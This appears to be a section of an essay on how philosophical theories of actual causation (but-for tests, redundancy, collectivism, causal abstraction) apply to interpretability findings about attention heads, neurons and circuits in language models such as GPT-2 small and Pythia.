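The answer can change if the experimenter replaces the opposing component's value with its value on an altered prompt. If the component subtracts 6 on that prompt, the replacement lowers "Paris" to 3 and "Rome" wins, so the component's subtracting only 2 passes the but-for test. It seems odd to call the component a cause of "Paris" winning because it could have subtracted more, just as it seemed odd to call the needless antidote a cause of the victim's survival. Either way, a researcher who calls such a component a cause should say what the comparison was.

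Opposing votes are also the most likely to break the assumption that components don't respond to one another. Suppose the opponent subtracts half of what the largest component writes. It subtracts 2 on the original run, and "Paris" wins by 7 to 4.5. Removing the vote of 4 also removes the opposition, so "Paris" still wins by 5 to 4.5, and the largest vote fails the but-for test. If we hold the opposition at its original value, "Paris" falls to 3 and loses, so the vote of 4 is a cause under both Halpern-Pearl definitions. L10H7 may be a real example, because it seems to oppose "Mary" less when the name movers are removed.

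### Facts from the subject and facts from the question

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied real votes of this kind in the language model Pythia-2.8b. They wrote 106 prompts covering 10 relations, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They kept only prompts for which the right answer had one of the ten highest logits, and usually it had the highest.

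They computed each component's vote for each token, and divided each head's vote between what it had read from the subject ("The Colosseum") and from the relation ("is in the country of"). They found four sources of votes:

- **Subject heads** get at least ten times as much of their vote for the right answer from the subject as from the relation. They extract facts about the subject even when these don't answer the question. For example, one promotes "basketball" on the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of".
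- **Relation heads** have the opposite ratio. They promote many possible answers, such as a range of countries, and do so to about the same extent whatever the subject is.
- **Mixed heads** take substantial votes from both.
- **Feed-forward layers** promote many answers of the right type and don't particularly favour the correct one.

For "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", "France" had the highest logit, "Belgium" came second and "Paris" third. Belgium is a country but not where the tower is, while Paris is where the tower is but not a country. Some made-up numbers show how the votes could lead to this result:

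| Source | "France" | "Belgium" | "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Relation heads | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Without the subject heads, "France" would only tie with "Belgium", and without the relation heads, it would only tie with "Paris". Each group of heads is therefore a but-for cause of "France" winning outright, and the two groups are joint causes rather than overdeterminers. But if researchers measured only the logit difference between "France" and "Belgium", the relation heads would seem to contribute nothing. Chughtai and colleagues make a similar criticism of the indirect-object research. Comparing "Mary" with "John" shows how GPT-2 small chooses between the two names, but not how it comes to predict a name at all.

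Their own illustration of adding votes is also a case of joint causes. A model has to decide whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to "true" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and "false" has a constant advantage of 1.5. "True" wins by 2 to 1.5 for the number 6, which gets both votes, but loses for 4 and 9, which get only one each.

The real votes may not be so evenly matched. Chughtai and colleagues say that most of the mechanisms could not do the task alone, but they don't try to quantify how important each one is. When they replaced the outputs of the top few relation heads with values from other runs, performance didn't fall on average, which they take as evidence that relation heads don't depend on the subject. This result doesn't show that the model could do without these heads' votes, because a head that ignores the subject would write much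 the same output for any subject.

Each group may also contain redundancy. Several relation heads promote countries, and so do the feed-forward layers, so removing one relation head might change nothing. Chughtai and colleagues' definition of additive mechanisms makes this possibility easy to overlook, because it requires components with different effects on the logits and excludes two identical ones. Most plausibly, the model needs votes from both the subject and the relation, and may have more of each than it needs. Researchers could test this by removing one relation head, then all of them, then all of them along with the feed-forward layers' votes for countries.

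### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) come closer to testing whether such votes are necessary, because they removed groups of them. They studied how four models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) complete arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =". They chose numbers small enough for the model to treat each as one token, so the answer, 158, is also a single token.

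A circuit in Llama3-8B preserved an average of 96 per cent of the model's performance across the four arithmetic operations when everything outside it was replaced with average values. The middle and late feed-forward layers produce the answer, and only about 200 neurons in each layer, or 1.5 per cent, are necessary for good performance. Of these neurons, 91 per cent could be matched to simple rules, called heuristics. For example, one neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and promotes the numbers in that range. Each such neuron adds only a little to the right answer.

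As with factual recall, whether a heuristic matters depends on which rival token the answer is compared with. The neuron for 150 to 180 helps 158 against 258 but does little to separate it from 159. A neuron that promoted even numbers would help 158 against 159 but do little against 258. If each neuron adds 2 to the score of every number that fits its rule, 158 gets 4, and 159 and 258 get 2 each. Removing either neuron would leave 158 tied with one of these rivals, so both are necessary for it to win outright.

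To test a heuristic, the researchers set all the neurons of its type to zero and measured accuracy on 100 prompts that fitted the heuristic and 100 that didn't. Accuracy on the prompts that fitted fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and accuracy on the others fell by less. So a typical heuristic was a but-for cause of the right answer on roughly three in ten of the prompts where it should apply, assuming that removing it corrected few wrong answers.

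On the remaining prompts, removing the heuristic doesn't show what role it played. It may have been a redundant cause, like any of the votes for "Paris" against 4.5, or too small to matter in any combination, like the vote of 2 against 6.5. Or its neurons may not have fired, since Nikankin and colleagues found that some are inactive on prompts that fit their rule. They also point out that other heuristics still support the right answer when one is missing, which fits the first possibility.

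In another experiment, they identified all the heuristics that should apply to a given prompt and removed neurons from several of them together. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of random neurons from heuristics that didn't apply. They repeated the experiment on versions of Pythia-6.9B saved during training, from step 23,000 to step 143,000. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero in every version.

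This is good evidence that the removed neurons usually include a blocking set. It doesn't show that each one was part of a cause, because a blocking set with irrelevant neurons added is still a blocking set. To find out, researchers would have to put neurons back one at a time until the right answer returned. Removing neurons in one layer also changes the input to the next, so some of the damage may come from later neurons responding differently rather than from the missing votes.

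The researchers also compared 50 prompts that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the prompts it got wrong, but their total contribution to the right answer was slightly smaller. The outcome therefore depends on the sum of the votes rather than their number, which is another reason to be cautious about measures of responsibility that count components. However, the comparison covers only support for the right answer. The model gives a wrong answer when another number has a higher logit, and the same heuristics may also have promoted that number.

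## Whether the cause is one component, a set or a shared variable

Removing one heuristic often left a model's arithmetic intact, while removing dozens of relevant neurons together reduced its accuracy to nearly zero. We could say that each of those neurons was a cause of the right answer, or that only the group was. We could also say that the neurons jointly carried one piece of information, and that this information was the cause, whichever neurons carried it.

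### Each rock or only the pair

Schaffer uses the name *individualism* for the view that each of two simultaneous throws causes the window to shatter. According to *collectivism*, the two throws together cause the shattering, but neither throw is itself a cause. "The two throws together" could mean one larger event made up of both throws, or the fact that at least one throw happened.

The but-for test leads to collectivism, because only the absence of both throws would have saved the window. Halpern's 2015 definition is close to collectivism, since it makes the pair a cause and each throw part of one. Schaffer also reports two more direct arguments. D.H. Mellor held that a cause must raise the probability of its effect, which one rock can't do if the other already makes the shattering certain. Louis Loeb thought we need two concepts of causation. Someone who recalls a name just as a friend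 whispers it still remembers it, so her memory must count individually as a cause. But Loeb finds it unclear that either of two assassins who shoot at once killed the victim.

Schaffer replies to Loeb that an unclear case is not evidence for either view. Against Mellor, he describes a vandal with a weak arm whose throw stops a stronger vandal from throwing. The weak vandal's throw breaks the window, even though it made the window less likely to break. Attention head L9H6 in GPT-2 small may be a real example, since it copies "Mary" to the output even though removing it raises the logit difference.

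Schaffer argues that each throw is a cause because it serves the purposes we use causes for. Knowing about one throw is enough to predict and explain the shattering, a harder throw would have broken the window differently, and a court would hold each vandal responsible. An unbroken process also leads from each throw to the window, as it does from a preempting cause but not from its backup. He then poses a dilemma for collectivists. If one rock causes nothing, the pair has a power that neither rock has. If each rock causes part of the shattering, that part is already enough to break a window, so it is hard to deny that the rock is a cause. He also explains why collectivism can sound right. People think of nine riflemen individually but of a firing squad as a unit, because the word "squad" makes the group the topic. A label such as "the name movers" may have the same effect on researchers.

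Most of this applies to OR. If A is on, we can predict Y, and A's output reaches Y without interruption. The point about harder throws does not apply, because A has only two values and switching it off changes nothing.

The dilemma is weaker for networks, where a pair of components can easily have a power that neither has alone. In Chen and colleagues' AND gate, one head alone produces nothing, but both together produce 1. Individualists and collectivists can agree that each head is a cause, because each passes the but-for test.

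The votes of 4, 3 and 2 for "Paris" against a rival at 4.5 are a harder case for both individualists and collectivists. No single vote is necessary or sufficient for the win, so the case doesn't meet Schaffer's definition of redundant causation, and knowing about one vote doesn't let us predict the win. But a collectivist can't name *the* pair that caused it either, because removing any two of the three votes would have prevented it. Individualism seems better here, since an individualist can at least say that each vote contributed to the winning total.

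### Single effects and interactions

Researchers who remove heads together can measure how far the result departs from the sum of the separate removals. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove a general formula for this. For two components, let *Y*(∅) be the score with nothing noised, *Y*(A) the score after noising A, and *Y*(A, B) the score after noising both. Then:

*Y*(∅) − *Y*(A, B) = [*Y*(∅) − *Y*(A)] + [*Y*(∅) − *Y*(B)] + xINT(A, B)

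xINT(A, B) = *Y*(A) + *Y*(B) − *Y*(A, B) − *Y*(∅)

The last term, the cross-interaction, is how much B's effect grows when A is removed, which equals how much A's effect grows when B is removed.

| Model | Components | Drop from the first alone | Drop from the second alone | Cross-interaction | Drop from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUM | A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| AND | A and B | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
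| OR | A and B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| BACKUP | A and R | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In OR, the whole effect is in the interaction. This may look like support for collectivism, but the formula also gives the pair in AND an interaction of −1, and nobody would conclude that the pair prevented the output. (The interaction effect for a single head has the opposite sign in these two-part models, because it subtracts the head's effect with the other part off from its effect with the other part on.)

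Larger sets have a term for every combination of two or more members. For a set *T*, the term is:

xINT(*T*) = −Σ (−1)^(|*T*| − |*R*|) *Y*(*R*), summed over every subset *R* of *T*

In the example of the three votes for "Paris", the model scores 1 if "Paris" wins and 0 if it loses. Each vote has a single effect of 0, and each of the three pairs has an interaction of 1. The term for all three votes together is −2, so the total is 0 + 3 − 2 = 1. Someone who measured only the single votes and the pairs would predict a drop of 3, but the score can fall by only 1.

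### Removing all 144 heads

Vaidvanathan and colleagues applied the formula to the indirect-object task, treating the 26 heads of the circuit as one component and GPT-2 small's other 118 heads as another. They noised each group at every position, using 1,000 pairs of prompts.

| Heads noised | Drop in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| 118 other heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

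The separate drops add up to 6.19, so the interaction is about −2.5 (reported as −2.52). Removing every head did less damage than removing the circuit alone, both on average and in 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

Only attention heads move information between positions, and each altered prompt ends in the same way as its original. Noising all 144 heads should therefore leave the last position as it was on the altered prompt, where nothing in particular favors "Mary" over "John". The drop of 3.68 is then the original names' whole contribution. Removing only the circuit produces a drop about 1.1 larger, so the remaining heads push the model toward the wrong name. One possible reason is that "John" occurs twice, and without the circuit nothing keeps the other heads from favoring it.

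The contribution of the 118 other heads therefore has no single value. They raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is working and lower it by 1.08 when it isn't. A Shapley value averages the two to give 0.18, which describes neither situation. Treating each group as a collective cause doesn't help either, because the circuit's effect also varies, from 4.75 with the other heads working to 2.24 without them. An effect of this kind belongs to a component or set *in a given setting*, and effects from different settings don't add up to the total.

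The same problem arises inside the circuit. The figures that Vaidvanathan and colleagues give for noising each head alone add up as follows:

| Heads | Number | Sum of single effects |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that help detect the repeated name | 9 | 3.42 |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | 3.67 |
| Name movers | 3 | 0.20 |
| Labelled backups | 8 | 0.45 |
| Negative name movers | 2 | −2.08 |
| Whole circuit | 26 | 5.66 |

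The total of 5.66 is fairly close to the 4.75 that the circuit loses when all its heads are removed together, but only because large errors cancel. The detecting heads and the S-inhibition heads have a combined score of 7.09, almost twice the effect of removing every head in the model. The two groups form a chain, so removing a head from either one damages the same signal, and adding their effects counts that signal twice. The 36 interactions between the groups sum to −3.49. The name movers, which write the answer, score almost nothing because other heads compensate for them.

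By contrast, interactions between the S-inhibition heads and the negative name movers are positive and sum to 2.62. The interaction in OR is also positive, but these heads aren't substitutes for one another. Removing L8H6 roughly halves L10H7's negative effect on "Mary", from 1.25 to 0.62, presumably because L10H7 responds to what the steered heads have written. Redundancy would also produce a positive interaction, so researchers need to know what the heads do before they can infer redundancy from one.

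### The cost of searching sets

Testing heads one at a time takes 144 experiments in GPT-2 small. Testing pairs takes 144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296, and testing triples takes 487,344. Testing every pair is feasible in a model this small, but if any one of three heads is enough to produce the output, removing only two of them will have no effect. There are about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets of heads, too many to test them all.

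Larger models and finer units make this worse. The models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have up to 1,188 attention heads and feed-forward blocks, which make about 705,000 pairs. Even the model with the fewest neurons has 229,376, which make about 26 billion pairs.

A cleverer search might avoid most of these tests, but Halpern's NP-completeness result applies even to a single variable. Roughly, the right witnesses are quick to check once found, but finding them may take time that grows exponentially with the size of the model. A collective cause must also meet a minimality condition, which requires that no smaller part of the set would do. One suitable set of witnesses is enough to show that a pair passes the but-for part of the test, but to show that neither member passes alone, we have to rule out every set of witnesses for each of them.

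These are worst cases, and a particular network may be much easier. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads without an exhaustive search because they already suspected that the name movers formed a group. Vaidvanathan and colleagues suggest automating this step by sorting components by function and then testing the groups. However, the search may then find only the kinds of redundancy that the sorting was designed to capture.

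### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even an exhaustive search may not lead to a single answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, which made it small enough to search completely. They called a part of the network a perfect circuit if it still gave the right answer on every test input after they deleted the rest.

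They found 85 perfect circuits. When they interpreted the units in each circuit as logic gates, an average of 536 interpretations per circuit fitted the activations. They also started from two ways of computing XOR and looked for units that behaved like the intermediate steps. Both ways fitted perfectly, in 159 different places altogether.

When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates reduced the number, up to about four gates. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

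These counts exaggerate the number of real alternatives, because a circuit didn't have to be minimal to count as perfect. By the same rule, OR has three perfect circuits (A alone, B alone, and both together). Someone who accepts the NESS condition can accept all three, since A and B are each a cause and the third circuit adds no further cause. The many interpretations are a bigger problem, because two accounts that assign different logic gates to the same unit can't both describe the steps the network carried out, and the usual tests don't distinguish between them. Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation in their experiments either.

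Results from such tiny networks may not apply to language models, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports a similar pattern in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, continuing "A B C D ... A B C" with "D". The researchers sorted tokens by how common they were in the training data and ran the ACDC search separately on rare and common ones. They ran it three times for each of five conditions in each model, which produced 75 circuits.

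*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found different connections in the circuits for copying rare and common tokens, but its results suggest that the models copy both in the same way. Connections found only for one kind of token also helped with the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core that most conditions shared was enough for at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Even repeated runs of the search on equally common tokens gave different circuits, which the paper attributes to the search choosing arbitrarily among connections that can replace one another.

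To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. In the six models where ablations had confirmed that the rules used different components, the method found different circuits with different functions. This makes the negative result for copying more convincing, though the study didn't look for differences between token positions or inside a component.

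Li and Subramani found that the circuit also depends on the search method. Two methods produced circuits for the same task that shared only 23 per cent of their combined components, while the circuits that one of these methods found for two different tasks shared 56 per cent. Redundancy could explain some of the disagreement between methods, but so could estimation error, because both methods estimate each component's importance from gradients instead of removing the component.

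Li and Subramani also compared whole components with single neurons. Under one of the methods, about 89 per cent of the components in a typical prompt's circuit recurred on at least half of the prompts for that task, but removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. With neurons, removing the task's own circuit did far more damage than removing another task's, but only about 4 per cent of a typical prompt's circuit recurred on half of the prompts. Li and Subramani conclude that whole components are too coarse to isolate what is special about a task, and that neurons are too fine to describe the task in general. An account of actual causes can accept this variation between prompts, because different neurons may cause "Mary" on different occasions, just as different people may throw the rock.

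### One variable carried by several components

If many interchangeable parts can do the same job, perhaps the cause is the result they produce rather than any of the parts. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, make this idea precise with a theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarizes a detailed one.

We start by sorting the detailed model's variables into groups, one for each variable in the simple model, and setting aside any that we want to ignore. We then choose a rule that translates the values of each group into a value of the simple variable. The summary is correct if two procedures always agree. In one, we change the detailed model, let it run and translate the result. In the other, we translate the change first and make it in the simple model. In symbols, with *L* for the detailed model, *H* for the simple one, *i* for the change, and *τ* and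 *ω* for the two translations:

*τ*(*L* after change *i*) = *H* after change *ω*(*i*)

Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂. One unit computes *x*₁ − *x*₂, another computes *x*₂ − *x*₁, and each outputs 0 if its result is negative. A third unit adds the numbers. The output is half the sum of the three units, so inputs of 5 and 3 give (2 + 0 + 8)/2 = 5. Geiger and colleagues drop the third unit by letting the output depend directly on the inputs. They then merge the first two units into one variable and reduce its values to two, "yes" if *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂ and "no" otherwise. The simple model makes this comparison and outputs the larger number.

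We can treat OR in the same way by merging A and B into a variable V, which is 1 if at least one of them is on and 0 if both are off. The simple model is then Y = V. Setting V to 0 prevents Y, so V is a but-for cause, and the redundancy is gone because nothing else in the simple model could have brought Y about.

V expresses the collectivist's "at least one throw happened" as a variable. It also settles the difficulty with Bunzl's intermediate event, M = A + B, where the answer depended on whether we compared M = 2 with M = 1 or M = 0. We merge 1 and 2 into one value because both lead to Y, so the only alternative left is 0.

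Geiger and colleagues connect this merging of values with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A bird that pecks at anything red is shown a crimson target, and pecks. Saying that the target's being crimson caused the peck would be misleading, because the bird would have pecked at a scarlet target too. Similarly, "L9H9 wrote 'Mary'" may be too specific a cause if the model would have given the same answer when another head wrote it. "Some head wrote 'Mary'" would then fit the effect better.

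This answer suits components that write the same thing into the residual stream, because an experimenter can change the stream after they have all written to it. The language model with built-in logical units, described earlier, fits this description, since many units in one layer carried the same feature. The theory allows a variable to be spread across many neurons, and it has an approximate version for summaries that are only nearly right.

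Researchers could test whether GPT-2 small's name movers and backups carry one variable by setting all of them to their values from a prompt whose answer is "Tom" and checking whether the output changes to "Tom". *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports swaps of this kind between prompts with rare and common tokens, and finds the internal representations interchangeable. This is evidence that the models represent both kinds of token in the same way, but it doesn't show that two heads active on one prompt carry a single variable.

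However, merging hides interactions within a group but not between groups. If we treat the name movers and the backups as two variables, the figures in *Conditional Co-Ablation* give an interaction of 0.72 between them, which disappears only if we merge all eleven heads. The circuit as a whole still interacts strongly with the other 118 heads. We could merge those too, but the explanation would then be that the attention heads together moved the name, which we already knew.

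The network itself is also still redundant. Geiger and colleagues translate only changes that set a whole group, so removing A alone has no counterpart in the model with V. That is acceptable if we want to know what information led to "Mary", but an engineer who plans to delete one head still needs the detailed model.

### Two inputs that are always equal

A small example shows how a shared variable can give credit to something that did nothing:

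- **TWIN:** U = P, W = Q, and Y = U, where the inputs P and Q always have the same value.

Only P affects Y, and Q's effect stops at W. In a simple model, an input V determines a middle step S, which determines Y. The correct summary matches V with P and S with U, but a researcher might wrongly match V with Q while still matching S with U.

As long as the inputs are both 0 or both 1, this summary passes every test. Q correctly predicts U and Y, and forcing U to 0 or 1 changes Y exactly as forcing S does in the simple model. The mistake appears only when the researcher sets P to 1 and Q to 0. The summary then predicts that Y will be 0, but Y is 1.

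Adding the condition that P and Q are equal makes the summary adequate for predicting Y but not for saying what caused Y, because Q played no part in producing Y even when the two were equal. Geiger and colleagues' definition can detect this error only if the changes it covers include setting Q separately from P. In many tasks, the inputs always match. In every indirect-object prompt, for example, the two occurrences of "John" are the same name, so researchers need prompts in which the two names differ to find out which one a head's signal comes from.

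We could avoid choosing between P and Q by merging them into one variable. This summary is also correct for equal inputs, but it treats P and Q alike. It also makes TWIN look just like OR and BACKUP, because in each model Y is 1 when both members of the pair are on and 0 when both are off.

| Model | Pair merged | Y with only the first on | Y with only the second on | Did the second help produce Y on the original run? |
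|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | A and B | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| BACKUP | A and R | 1 | 1 | No |
| TWIN | P and Q | 1 | 0 | No |

Turning on one member at a time rules out Q as a cause, because Q can't produce Y, but it doesn't rule out R, which can. To rule out R, researchers have to look at the original run and see that B, the only route from R to Y, was off. Merging heads into a shared variable is therefore safest as a last step, after researchers have established that each head was active and that its output reached the answer. The variable is then a fair summary of what the heads did together. If researchers merge the heads first, because they share a name or because removing them together breaks the behaviour, the group may include heads that did nothing.
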